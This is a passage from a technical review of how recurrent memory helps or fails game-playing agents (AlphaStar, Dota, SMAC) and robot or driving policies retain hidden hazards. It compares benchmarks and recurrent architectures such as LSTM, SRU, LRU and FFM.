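Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's list of units omitted enemy units hidden by the fog. OpenAI Five had last-seen entries for heroes, but AlphaStar had no equivalent, so its LSTM was the main place it could store a record of a hidden unit.

The January 2019 version of AlphaStar had an LSTM with three layers of 384 units, or 1,152 memory cells in total. The LSTM updated its state each time AlphaStar acted, about 1,000 times in an average game. Information therefore had to persist through far fewer updates than in OpenAI Five, but the state that held it was smaller.

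A programmer asked Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar project with David Silver, how the agent knew which buildings it had already made. Vinyals replied that the network received a list of them, and that even without the list, its LSTM would keep track of all the actions the agent had issued and all the places its camera had visited. However, an LSTM can lose information it has received. His answer also concerned AlphaStar's own buildings and actions, and he did not mention any measurement of what the LSTM retained about the enemy.

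Silver added that AlphaStar did not explicitly model what its opponent could see. Some poker programs calculate probabilities for the opponent's cards, but AlphaStar learned whatever behavior worked best against its opponents. Anything like a belief state about hidden units had to emerge from training. The value network also received the opponent's observations during training, which may have encouraged one to form.

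The published experiments on AlphaStar's design do not show how much the LSTM contributed, because Vinyals and colleagues did not vary it. They added other components one at a time to a basic network that imitated human players, and its win rate against a built-in opponent rose from 0% to 87%. These components included a Transformer for processing the list of units and a mechanism for selecting among them.

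### The loss to MaNa

In December 2018, AlphaStar won all five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. In those matches, it could read the details of every visible unit on the map at once. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera around the map, as human players do. MaNa beat a prototype of this version in a live broadcast in January 2019.

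AlphaStar was ahead early in the game. MaNa then used a Warp Prism, a flying transport, to drop two Immortals at the edge of AlphaStar's base. Immortals are heavily armored ground units that are strong against Stalkers, which made up most of AlphaStar's army. The whole army turned back to defend the base. MaNa picked up the Immortals and withdrew into the fog, and when AlphaStar's army set out again, he repeated the raid. While the army went back and forth, MaNa built a force that could defeat it, then attacked and won.

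This looks like forgetting. Whenever the transport left view, AlphaStar behaved as if the danger had passed, and it responded to each return as if to something new. A network that forgot the transport as soon as the fog covered it would behave this way.

A network that remembered every raid but had never learned a better response would behave the same way. A good response would have been to leave a few Stalkers at home or build Phoenixes, which can attack flying units, but AlphaStar kept building Oracles, which cannot. It also made its largest error, sending its entire army against two units, while those units were in plain sight, so forgetting does not explain that error.

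TLO's comments support the idea of a learned habit. After he and MaNa reviewed the replays of the ten earlier games, he said that the agents often pulled back a large part of their forces to deal with a small raid. DeepMind used different agents in different games, and none of the agents in those ten games had to control a camera. The habit had therefore appeared before the loss, in other agents.

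AlphaStar may have had this habit because its training opponents seldom exploited it. The prototype had trained for only seven days. Against the other agents in DeepMind's training league, it rated almost as high as the version without a camera, at more than 7,000 points, above most professionals. This rating doesn't measure weaknesses that no opponent in the league exploits. In the reduced version of the later AlphaStar's training, adding one kind of agent that looked for such weaknesses raised the main agent's Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding a second kind raised it to 1,824. More varied opponents thus made the agent stronger with no change to its memory, although Vinyals and colleagues do not say whether this also fixed its response to raids.

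The camera probably weakened AlphaStar's play too. In later tests of agents that only imitated humans, the win rate against a built-in opponent was 96% without the camera and 87% with it. An agent that has to choose where to look can overlook a raid, and it has more trouble directing several groups of units at once, which could make it harder to split the army between attack and defense. But the prototype noticed the raids, since its army returned to base each time.

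Silver said afterward that MaNa seemed to have found a weakness, but that it was hard to tell whether the cause was the camera, the shorter training, different opponents or something else. One game is not enough to identify the cause. The simplest explanation is that AlphaStar had not learned a good response to this kind of raid, and forgetting may have made its response worse.

Memory also matters because AlphaStar's weights were fixed during the game, so it could adapt to MaNa only through its recurrent state. To stop falling for the trick after the third or fourth raid, it would have needed both some record of the earlier raids and a learned rule that repeated raids call for a different defense.

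Researchers with access to the network could test the memory explanation by replaying the situation with the fog removed around the transport. If the agent still sent its army back and forth while it could see the transport waiting outside the base, forgetting would not be the cause. If it left some units at home to guard the base, forgetting probably caused the original failure. This can't be tested from the public replays because they record the game's events but not the LSTM's state.

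### What players and spectators reported

Other reports of possible forgetting come from people who watched the games. These reports can help researchers choose what to test, but the viewers could not see the agents' internal states or repeat a situation with one thing changed.

The most suggestive example involves AlphaStar's Phoenixes, which can lift an enemy ground unit into the air, where it is helpless. A spectator described a game against MaNa in which the Phoenixes lifted a Stalker at the front of an advancing army, then dropped it once the rest of the army came into view. They did this several times, wasting energy they needed for later lifts. The spectator asked whether AlphaStar forgot the army existed as soon as it was out of sight.

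If only seconds passed between the attempts, gradual fading is an unlikely cause. In the tests by Wang, He and Jin, even simple recurrent networks kept a yes-or-no cue for more than 100 steps. AlphaStar might never have stored information about the army in its LSTM, or it might have stored it but not used it when choosing a target. It might also have learned to try a lift whenever it saw an isolated unit and to retreat whenever it saw an army, without weighing one against the other.

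Players and spectators also criticized AlphaStar's scouting and its play late in the game. MaNa thought its worst trait was its tendency to stay with basic units instead of moving on to advanced ones, and TLO agreed that its choice of units was a weakness. One spectator felt that it ran out of ideas about nine minutes into the game it lost. Poor scouting is a failure to observe threats rather than to remember them. Running out of ideas could mean that the agent was forgetting the early game, but long games may also have been rare in training. Silver disputed part of the criticism, saying that many of the agents changed their choice of units considerably in response to what they saw.

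Spectators had similar doubts about OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, which seemed to play poorly in slow, defensive games or when they were behind. The developers, Berner and colleagues, report that early in training the agent favored large group fights over gathering resources. It often won in under 20 minutes, but if opponents avoided the early fights, it fell behind, could not recover, and lost games that often lasted over 45 minutes. Later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind. The spectators may therefore have noticed a real weakness in long games that was caused by the agent's strategy rather than its memory.

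### Full StarCraft II games without memory

Removing memory is a more systematic way to find out what it contributes. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) did this with an improved version of AlphaStar's network. Its agents learned from recordings of about 1.4 million human games, without practicing by playing. In the memory comparison, the agents learned only to predict what the human player did next. Each then played full games against the strongest built-in opponent that follows the game's rules.

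| Memory | Win rate |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 70% |
| None | 84% |
| Transformer, 10 billion training observations | 85% |
| Transformer, 20 billion training observations | 89% |

The agent without memory did much better than the one with an LSTM. The agent with a Transformer at first only matched the one without memory, but it did better after Mathieu and colleagues doubled its training to 2 × 10^10 observations. The agent without memory had stopped improving at 10^10 observations.

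The LSTM predicted the human players' actions more accurately than the network without memory, yet it won fewer games. A plausible explanation is that human actions follow patterns. A player who has just given three move orders will probably give a fourth, and a network with memory can use this to predict the next action without taking the situation into account. When the network plays, however, its memory contains its own actions, including its mistakes, and it may continue those instead. Mathieu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found a related problem. When they gave the network the previous action's location on the map, it overfitted to the recordings.

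Some of the gap may have nothing to do with memory. Using more observations in each training update raised the win rate without memory from 70% with 8,192 observations to 79% with 16,384 and 84% with 32,768. The largest number that fit in the computer's memory depended on the method, and an LSTM has to train on sequences, which take up more room than single observations. If the LSTM trained with 16,384 observations per update, its 70% win rate should be compared with 79%, and if it trained with 8,192, there would be no gap. Mathieu and colleagues also trained only one network for each setting, so chance differences between runs may have contributed.

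The built-in program is also a weak opponent for AlphaStar, whose final version beat it in every game, so forgetting may rarely hurt an agent that plays against it. Some effects of past events also stay visible in the game. If the agent builds anti-aircraft defenses when it sees the enemy's aircraft factory, it can still see the defenses later, even if it has no record of the factory.

These results show that an agent can play whole games of StarCraft II reasonably well without a memory, and that adding an LSTM does not automatically help. They do not show that memory is useless against strong players. The best agents without memory in *AlphaStar Unplugged* won at least 90% of their games against an older AlphaStar agent that had an LSTM but only imitated humans. The final AlphaStar, which also had an LSTM and had trained extensively against other agents, reached an Elo rating of 2,968, compared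 with 1,578 for the best agent without memory. But it also used several orders of magnitude more computing, so its lead doesn't show that the LSTM helped.

### Small StarCraft II battles without memory

Agents without memory did even better in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of 14 short battles that researchers often use to test teams of agents. Each agent controls one unit that can see only a limited distance, and the team fights units controlled by the game's built-in program. The agents do not scout a map, build a base or choose a strategy.

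*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) used small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and no recurrent state. Over ten training runs per StarCraft II battle, the median win rate was at least 91% in ten battles, between 78% and 87% in three others, and 0% in the remaining one, where three Stalkers face five Zealots. The agents failed there because they had learned that keeping the enemies alive earned more reward than killing them, not because they lacked memory.

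Each unit sees only part of the battle, but little of what it misses matters. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduces a revised version of the challenge, points out that the units see so far that most of them share the important observations. The paper also explains that if a battle always starts the same way and every action always has the same effect, a team can win by replaying a fixed sequence of actions, knowing only the time and which unit is which. The original battles nearly meet these conditions because their starting positions hardly vary.

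*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) makes the same criticism and offers a harder version, MessySMAC. It adds randomness to the units' observations and to the start of each battle, and the enemy can ambush the team during the opening phase. In the original battles, the first observations are so similar from one game to the next that the time step alone is enough to distinguish them from later ones. An agent that succeeds there without memory has not had to deal with a hidden threat like the enemy building in the fog.

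## Do robots and vehicles forget hazards that leave their view?

A robot's sensors cover only part of its surroundings. A forward-facing camera can't show a pit once the robot has turned away, or a rival car that is beside it. A robot can also forget its own actions, such as switching on a stove. A threat can get lost at the same stages as in StarCraft, but the robot's movement adds a difficulty because it changes where a hidden hazard lies relative to the robot.

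### When a robot needs a memory

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-Remember*, define when a visuomotor policy, which turns camera images into movements, has a memory problem. Let o_t be the current observation, h_t everything the robot saw and did before step t, and h_(t−k:t) the last k steps of that history. The memory length of a task is the smallest k for which

π*(a_t | h_t, o_t) = π*(a_t | h_(t−k:t), o_t) at every step t

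Here π* is the expert policy the robot should imitate. A policy has a memory problem exactly when the memory length exceeds the policy's context length, which is the number of recent steps it receives as input.

A recurrent policy takes in one observation at a time, so in almost any partially observable task it has a memory problem, meaning that it has to store information from earlier observations. Whether it fails depends on what its recurrent state retains.

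Suppose a robot that makes 10 decisions a second sees a pit, turns away, and backs toward it five seconds later, with no sign of the pit's location in between. Avoiding the pit then requires a memory of at least 50 frames. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) surveyed the fixed windows of well-known robot policies and found that the widest held 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds at this rate. OpenVLA, a widely used policy, takes a single image. With any of these policies, the pit would have left the window before the robot backed toward it. Keeping only every fourth frame would stretch a 16-frame window to six seconds, but a pit visible for less than 0.4 seconds could then fall between two stored frames.

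### Robot arms that have to recall a cue

*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) introduced MIKASA-Robo, a set of 32 simulated tasks for a robot arm. In RememberColor, the arm's cameras show a colored cube for five steps, then an empty table for five more. Three, five or nine cubes then appear, and the arm has to touch the one with the original color. In the shell game, mugs cover a ball after five steps, and the arm has to touch the mug covering the ball.

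With three colors, an agent with an LSTM did better than one without memory. With five or nine colors, both almost never succeeded. Forgetting can't fully explain this, because an arm that forgot the color and touched a cube at random would succeed in 20% of trials with five colors. The delay was also short compared with the 128 steps over which Wang, He and Jin's GRU agents kept a cue. An agent without memory learned every task when it received the simulator's full information, including the answer, so the movements were learnable. The LSTM agent probably never learned to connect the color in the image with a stored memory and a reaching movement.

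Cherepanov and colleagues also tested vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models predict several movements at once and carry them out before predicting again. The table gives success rates in percent, with the rate for a random choice in the last row.

| Model | Movements per prediction | Shell game | 3 colors | 5 colors | 9 colors |
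|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo-small | 4 | 46 | 45 | 17 | 11 |
| OpenVLA | 4 | 12 | 21 | 9 | 8 |
| OpenVLA | 8 | 47 | 59 | 16 | 6 |
| π0 | 4 | 33 | 35 | 22 | 15 |
| Random choice | | 33 | 33 | 20 | 11 |

Octo's ten-step window still included the end of the cue when the cubes appeared at step 10, but not by step 14. OpenVLA received only the current images, yet it beat chance with three colors when it predicted eight movements at a time. The researchers suggest that predicting a long series of movements lets the model commit to a plan while the cue is still visible, so it doesn't need memory. Predicting eight movements at a time did not help with five or nine colors.

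The 2026 version has 90 tasks and runs at 10 steps a second. Some tasks require the arm to test several objects and remember which ones it has tested. Without such a record, a household robot told to wipe a microwave door could keep wiping it forever. Cherepanov and colleagues could calculate how long the cue stays hidden before the arm has to use it for 70 of the tasks. In 28 of those, the cue stays hidden for more than 16 frames.

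π0.5, a model that receives only the current images, succeeded in 21% of trials after training on 14 of the tasks. In seven of these tasks, the arm had to choose among equally likely objects. It succeeded in 33 of 140 trials, close to the 35 or so expected if it had chosen at random and always completed the movement. This is much better evidence of missing information than a success rate near zero would be, because the arm could evidently carry out the task.

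A recurrent memory can supply that information. Cherepanov and colleagues report that in a related project, μVLA, adding a recurrent module to a version of OpenVLA raised average success from 42% to 84% on the five training tasks. On 18 other tasks, it rose from 7% to only 23%, so a lot of what the module learned to store was specific to its training tasks.

### Choosing which moments to keep

Yu and colleagues treat memory as a problem of selection. A good memory m_t should maximize

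I(a_t; m_t | o_t)

A memory is useful for the information it gives about the expert's action beyond what the current observation shows. A change in lighting alters every pixel but may reveal nothing about what to do next, so keeping the frames that changed most wastes space.

Divide-and-Remember turns patches of past images into tokens, which are vectors that describe each patch. A small network scores the tokens in each slice of 2K tokens and keeps the best K, where K is usually 64. The method then merges the kept tokens from neighboring slices and repeats the selection until only K remain. The network learns which tokens to keep by reducing errors in the robot's predicted movements, without labels for important moments.

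They tested it on RoboMME, a benchmark of 16 simulated manipulation tasks. All the policies in the table use π0.5, and those with a memory use 64 memory tokens. In SwingXtimes, the robot must keep count of repeated movements, and in RouteStick it must reproduce a demonstrated sequence. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Memory | All 16 tasks | SwingXtimes | RouteStick |
|---|---|---|---|
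| None | 17.9 | 35.6 | 4.7 |
| Recurrent belief (RB-VLA) | 28.5 | 86.0 | under 1 |
| Learned summary of each step (HAMLET) | 32.2 | 81.1 | 9.6 |
| Divide-and-Remember | 38.6 | 95.3 | 59.3 |

The recurrent memory counted well but almost never reproduced the route. A network that updates its state at every step can easily add one to a count, but a compressed state tends to lose the spatial detail of a path. A robot with such a memory might record that it had passed three hazards but not where they were.

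Choosing carefully what to store matters most when memory is small. With 64 tokens, storing evenly spaced frames gave a success rate of 27.9%, well below that of Divide-and-Remember. With 512 tokens, the two methods' success rates were 44.5% and 46.4%, respectively.

Some failures had nothing to do with memory. No method exceeded a 3.3% success rate at inserting a peg into a box. In one recorded attempt, the robot chose the correct end of the peg and the correct side of the box, then failed at the insertion.

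On a real robot, Divide-and-Remember succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, compared with 22 for a policy using evenly spaced frames and 3 for a policy without memory. The longest task took up to four minutes. In a drawing task, the policy without memory failed nine times, and in eight of those attempts it began with the same leftward movement regardless of the pattern it had seen.

In *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) studied household tasks that last up to eight minutes. In one, the robot must heat a stove for four, six or eight minutes, so it has to know when the heating started. Their policy, HALO, adds an entry to its memory every eight steps. At each decision, it compares the current situation with all the stored entries and uses only the eight best matches. During training, it also learns to answer questions about the recording,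 such as where an object was in an earlier frame.

In simulation, HALO succeeded in 41% of trials on average, compared with 22% for a standard Transformer that used its whole history. Without the training questions, HALO reached 31%. The study also tested other memories on two of the tasks, finding an object seen earlier and returning an object to its original container:

| Memory | Find object | Return to container |
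|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 14% | 12% |
| Transformer with a limited window | 13% | 16% |
| HALO | 64% | 32% |

The LSTM did no better than the policy with a limited window, although it could in principle carry information from any point in the trial. Each policy learned from only 50 demonstrations per task in simulation, so the result is better evidence about learning from little data than about the limits of an LSTM.

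On real robots, HALO succeeded in 55 of 100 trials and the standard Transformer in 36. On the stove task, HALO succeeded in 12 of 20 trials and the Transformer in 8, a difference that chance could explain. Shah and colleagues sorted the failures in the real object-finding task and found that HALO reduced memory failures by 25 percentage points and manipulation failures by 8.

### Keeping a hazard in the right place

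Suppose a robot sees a pit three meters ahead and then turns 90 degrees to the left. The pit is now three meters to its right. If the robot perfectly retains the record "three meters ahead", it will avoid empty ground and may step sideways into the pit. With x as the distance ahead and y as the distance to the left, a left turn by an angle θ changes a remembered position to

x' = x cos θ + y sin θ

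y' = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The robot also has to subtract the distance it has traveled. Each update multiplies stored numbers by numbers that depend on the latest movement. An LSTM computes new content for a cell by adding a term from the current input to a term from the old state. Its forget gate multiplies, but only by a number between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a stored coordinate but can't change "ahead" to "right" by itself.

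Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation*, tested whether recurrent networks learn this correction. A simulated robot moved along a path, observed landmarks and received exact information about its own movement. At the end, the network had to report each landmark's category and its position relative to the robot. An LSTM recalled every category correctly but misplaced the landmarks, with larger errors for those it had seen earlier. Two newer linear recurrences designed for long memory, S4 and Mamba, placed them even less accurately.

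The proposed solution, a spatially enhanced recurrent unit (SRU), adds a multiplication to the LSTM's candidate for storage:

z_t = tanh(s_t · (W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b))

Here x_t is the current input, W, U and b are learned weights, and s_t is another set of numbers computed from x_t. The multiplication lets the robot's latest movement rescale or reverse what the network takes from the old state. The full SRU also has a modified gate.

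Yang and colleagues then trained robots to reach a goal using a forward-facing depth camera with a 105-degree field of view and a 10-meter range. The table gives success rates from 4,800 trials in new simulated environments.

| Terrain | LSTM | SRU |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 70.3% | 76.0% |
| Pillars | 78.2% | 81.0% |
| Stairs | 33.1% | 82.8% |
| Pits | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| Overall | 63.5% | 78.9% |

In one example, the LSTM robot turned and failed to avoid pits it had already seen, while the SRU robot avoided them even when moving backward. This is very close to the failure in question. Across all pit trials, however, the SRU raised success by only three percentage points. Most routes may not have required the robot to remember a hidden pit, or the SRU may often have failed too, and the success rates don't distinguish between these explanations. The largest gain came on stairs, where the steps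 block much of the view.

The SRU's advantage depended as much on its training as on its design. The researchers trained two policies side by side and nudged each toward the other's choices. Without this technique, the SRU's overall advantage fell from 15 points to 4.

Yang and colleagues also tested a policy that received its four most recent frames. At five decisions a second, four frames cover less than a second, during which a robot moving at 1.5 meters a second travels about a meter. The policy reached the goal in 38.2% of trials. Replacing the four frames with an SRU raised this to 66.3%. The researchers acknowledge that the SRU's memory still decays exponentially and that they don't know exactly what it retains during navigation.

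### Rival cars outside the camera's view

In a car race, a hidden hazard also moves by itself. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that beat the best human drivers using a forward camera and measurements from its own car, but it raced alone. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that raced against 19 rivals controlled by Gran Turismo 7's built-in program. The agent started each race in last place. With its rear-view mirror masked, it could not see cars beside or behind it. Its memory was a GRU with 512 numbers, which it updated 10 times a second.

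On the Tokyo track, the agent won by larger margins than a human champion racing against the same program. Its results got worse when Lee and colleagues reduced the recurrent state to 128 numbers, and when they removed the GRU, the agent overtook no cars. They conclude that the GRU helps the agent track cars outside the camera's view and estimate their speed.

The experiment doesn't separate remembering hidden rivals from estimating the speed of visible ones. A single image doesn't show speed, so an agent without memory lacks information it needs even when every relevant car is in view. An agent given a few stacked frames instead could estimate the speed of visible cars but would soon lose track of hidden ones. If it overtook as well as the GRU agent, remembering hidden rivals would not explain the result.

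The researchers also traced which parts of earlier images influenced a later action and found that the agent used information missing from the final image. This shows that the agent used its memory, but it doesn't show how long the agent could track a hidden car.

On the Sarthe track, the agent spent more time in contact with other cars than the human champion did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the game, since most collisions happened at the first corner. The agent could also have hit cars because it forgot they were alongside. Separate counts of collisions with cars in view and with cars that had recently left view would help show whether this happened.

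### When imitation teaches a robot to repeat itself

Many robot policies learn by imitation, adjusting their weights to predict what an expert did in recorded demonstrations. A longer history should improve these predictions, but it also lets a policy score well by repeating the expert's previous action. Suppose a driver switches between accelerating and braking once every five seconds, and the recording has 10 frames a second. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts 49 of every 50 actions correctly, but it misses every switch, which is when the decision matters.

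The previous action in the history is the expert's during training but the policy's own on the road, so a car that has learned to copy that action may never start braking. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a car that brakes late or not at all when it meets a pedestrian. The policy's errors are low on both the training and test recordings, so the problem shows up only when the policy drives.

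*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) measured the shortcut of repeating past actions by checking how well past actions predicted the next one. Past actions predicted the imitating policies' next actions better than the expert's. In one case, a simulated walker fell because its policy kept repeating the right knee's previous action, so the knee stayed extended when it should have bent. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that removing past actions from the input may not be enough, because a policy can often infer them from a series of images.

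A car that has learned to copy its own previous actions can seem to have forgotten a pedestrian when it drives on, even though the pedestrian may be in plain view. A larger memory would not help and could make this shortcut easier to learn. The LSTM in *AlphaStar Unplugged* may have learned the same shortcut.

A policy can also depend on history that its task does not require. *WorldToken* (2026) tested 50 policies trained with ten time steps of history. When they received only one step, their average success was 27.9%. Policies trained with one step reached 47.2%.

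*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that many robot policies leave out history altogether. Its method instead trains the policy to predict its past actions as well as the next one, so that it retains useful information about them. Divide-and-Remember excludes past actions from its memory to avoid copying them, whereas HALO stores them but limits how many old entries can influence each decision.

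HALO's limit also addresses a related problem. Small mistakes take a robot into situations the expert never encountered, which then enter its memory. The more of this unfamiliar history a policy uses, the further it can drift from the expert's behavior.

### When a short memory is enough

A robot can safely forget a hazard if its sensors will detect the hazard again in time for it to react. Golowich and colleagues' theory of observable tasks generalizes this condition. A robot driving forward at 1.5 meters a second, with a clear view 10 meters ahead, sees a pit more than six seconds before reaching it. If it makes five decisions a second, it has about 33 chances to respond, even if it forgot an earlier sighting.

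Short histories can also be enough for tracking motion. The policies in *WorldToken* kept most of their performance with five steps of history instead of ten, but all of them got worse with one or two. A robot arm can solve ten of the 90 tasks in the 2026 MIKASA benchmark by reacting to what it sees, because the cue never leaves view.

The same robot needs a longer memory when it backs up, turns into a space it has just passed, or moves where stairs or walls block its view. With a rear-facing camera, the robot would not need to remember a pit behind it unless something blocked the camera's view.

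## Do better recurrent networks keep information longer?

Changing how a recurrent network updates its state can make it remember information for longer without enlarging the state. The main designs differ in how much of the old state they keep at each step. Some keep an amount fixed during training, while others can adjust the amount with each new observation.

### Slow gates from the start

An LSTM whose forget gates start too low loses a sighting within seconds and gets almost no training signal to keep it. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, proposed starting the gates at slow settings instead. A gate's starting value depends mainly on its bias, a constant that the network adds to the gate's weighted sum. If the forget gate is 1 − 1/T, about 37% of a cell's content remains after T steps, so T measures how long the cell remembers. Their method, chrono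 initialization, sets the biases of each cell to

b_f = log(u), with u drawn at random between 1 and T_max − 1

b_i = −b_f

Here b_f is the forget gate's bias, b_i is the input gate's bias, and T_max is the longest delay the engineer expects. The forget gate then starts near u/(u + 1) and the input gate near 1/(u + 1), which spreads the cells' memory times evenly between 2 and T_max steps.

For a five-minute delay at 7.5 observations a second, T_max is 2,250. The cells that forget most slowly start with a forget bias of about 7.7, which gives a gate value of 0.99956. About 57% of cells keep at least a tenth of their content for five minutes. With a forget bias of 1, a common older choice, the gate starts at 0.73 and a cell keeps less than a ten-thousandth of its content after four seconds.

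Tallec and Ollivier tested this on a copying task, in which a network reads ten symbols, waits, and then reproduces them. With waits of 500 and 2,000 steps, LSTMs with chrono initialization did far better than LSTMs with a forget bias of 1. They also learned to add two marked numbers from a sequence of 750 numbers seven times faster. Chrono initialization hardly helped with predicting the next character of a text, which depends mostly on recent characters. In all these tasks, the network is given the right answer during training, which is a much clearer signal than losing a game minutes after seeing a threat.

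With the slow setting, the input gate in the slowest cells starts at 0.0004, so a new sighting barely changes what they store until training makes the gate open for it. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the paired biases make an LSTM start out like a GRU, in which a single gate both removes old content and admits new content. According to *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026), later analyses found that the forget gate is the main influence on how long an LSTM remembers.

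Tallec and Ollivier also showed why a gate can do more than a fixed decay rate. They trained networks to recall the previous character of a sequence, then stretched the sequence by repeating characters. Networks with one learned but constant decay rate per unit performed perfectly when every character appeared the same number of times, but not when the number varied. Gated networks handled both cases. The LSTM's advantage in the Endless T-Maze with random corridor lengths fits this result.

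### Combining observations in any order

An LSTM's memory also suffers from noise, because every new observation can disturb the stored numbers. Beck, Ciosek and colleagues (2020), in *AMRL*, added a second memory that ignores the order of events. Half of the LSTM's output h_t goes into an aggregator, which in the best version keeps the largest value each number has ever had:

m_t = max(m_(t−1), h_t)

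The action rule reads m_t together with the other half of h_t. If a sighting pushes a number to its highest possible value, no later observation can lower it. Another version keeps the average of all outputs so far. During training, both versions pass the error signal back as if the aggregator had copied its input, so the signal doesn't fade there.

In one test, the agent had to remember a cue along a corridor of 100 squares while each observation also contained a random 1 or −1. The LSTM failed, but the agents with aggregators learned about as fast as they had without the noise. In a harder version, the agent also had to solve a small task at every step. Both aggregators came close to the best possible reward of 13.9, while no other network exceeded 10.4.

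Across all the tests, which included mazes in Minecraft, the version with the maximum earned 19% more reward than an LSTM with the same number of parameters and 9% more than a much larger network with an external memory. These comparisons are with alternatives available in 2020.

A maximum works well for facts that stay true, such as a passcode. But if a scout later finds the enemy building destroyed, the maximum still records the building, so the agent has to store its destruction separately.

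### Updating at two speeds

A memory can also last longer if it changes less often. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe a DeepMind agent that played Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. A game lasts five minutes, or 4,500 steps. The agent had a fast LSTM with state h_t, which changed at every step, and a slow LSTM with state s_t:

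s_t = g(h_(t−1), s_(t−1)) if t is a multiple of τ

s_t = s_(t−1) otherwise

The slow network updates once every τ steps, and its state does not decay between updates. Training selected τ from a range of about 5 to 20. If both networks kept 99% of their content per update, the fast one would lose half of it in 4.6 seconds and the slow one, at τ = 20, in 92 seconds. The slow network also predicted an internal variable that the fast network used to choose actions, and training penalized the fast network for departing from that prediction. But the slow network receives no direct input from the game, so information from a brief glimpse has to stay in the fast network until the next slow update.

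The Capture the Flag agent won more often than strong human players. Jaderberg and colleagues trained probes on its recurrent state and found that it represented past events particularly well. A probe could detect when both flags were lying away from their bases with a score of 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by self-play and 50% for guessing. The slow network may not explain this gap, because the two agents had different rewards and training opponents, and the Capture the Flag agent also had an external memory. The slow network's effect on strategy is clearer, since only agents with two speeds learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Adding more than two speeds made little difference.

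### Linear recurrences

The Linear Recurrent Unit, or LRU, drops the gates. Its update is

h_t = Λ h_(t−1) + B o_t

B is a table of weights and o_t is the input. Λ multiplies each stored number by its own factor λ, called an eigenvalue of the update. Each λ is a complex number, with a size that sets how much of the stored number survives a step and an angle that rotates it. The LRU computes λ from two parameters:

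λ = exp(−exp(ν) + iφ)

Because exp(ν) is always positive, the size of λ is always below 1, so the state can't explode. At ν = −9.2, the size is 0.9999. According to Zhao and colleagues' theory, such slow decay is useful when the hidden situation is predictable, and the more predictable it is, the closer the eigenvalues should be to size 1.

Linearity also speeds up training. Two successive steps of one unit combine into a single step of the same form:

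h_2 = λ² h_0 + λ B o_1 + B o_2

A computer can therefore merge steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. A sequence of 1,024 steps takes about ten rounds of merging instead of 1,024 updates in a row. An LSTM has to process steps one at a time because its gates depend on the previous state.

*Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied S5, a closely related linear recurrence, to agents that learn from reward. Training sequences often contain the end of one game and the start of the next, so the researchers changed S5 so it could clear its state partway through a sequence. S5 outperformed LSTMs with the same number of parameters and ran nearly twice as fast. It also did well on the hard version of Repeat Previous, a POPGym task in which the agent keeps naming the value it saw a fixed number of steps ago. Earlier models had struggled with this task.

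Linear recurrences do not perform best on every task. Wang, He and Jin report scores on a scale from about −1 to 1. On the medium version of Repeat Previous, an LRU scored 1.00 and a GRU scored −0.39. On the medium version of Repeat First, the GRU scored 0.66 and the LRU scored −0.50, no better than an agent without memory. Repeat First has a shortcut that needs little memory, so the LRU may have scored poorly because it failed to learn the task rather than because it forgot.

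### From fixed decay to selective erasure

Morad, Liwicki and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory*, built forgetting into a linear recurrence on purpose. Their network, FFM, borrows from psychological models in which memories blend together and fade. Its state is a table of complex numbers, and each entry follows

S_jk(t) = exp(−α_j − iω_k) · S_jk(t−1) + x_j(t)

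Here x_j(t) is one feature of the new observation, after a gate has reduced the features that seem unimportant. The decay rate α_j sets how fast that feature fades. The stored number rotates like a clock hand at rate ω_k, so a later part of the network can compute how old the memory is. Training sets both rates, and they stay constant during a game.

FFM had the highest average reward across 52 tasks and three learning algorithms, and trained nearly 100 times faster than a GRU. Its average score on POPGym was 0.399. Removing decay caused the largest drop of any single change, to 0.333, which was below the GRU's score. Keeping decay fixed at its starting values lowered the score only to 0.390, so learning the exact rates added little. In a version of Repeat Previous where the agent must recall the value from 32 steps ago, the part of the agent that chose actions learned to let memories fade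 after about 32 steps.

FFM's constant rates are probably why it could not replace old cues in the Endless T-Maze when corridor lengths varied. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, let each observation decide what to erase. Their network, SHM, stores a matrix M_t and updates it by

M_t = C_t ⊙ M_(t−1) + U_t

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of C_t multiplies the matching entry of the old matrix. U_t contains the new information, stored as a value under a key, and a gate sets its strength. To read the memory, the network multiplies M_t by a query computed from the current observation. The erasing matrix is

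C_t = 1 + tanh(θ_t ⊗ v(x_t))

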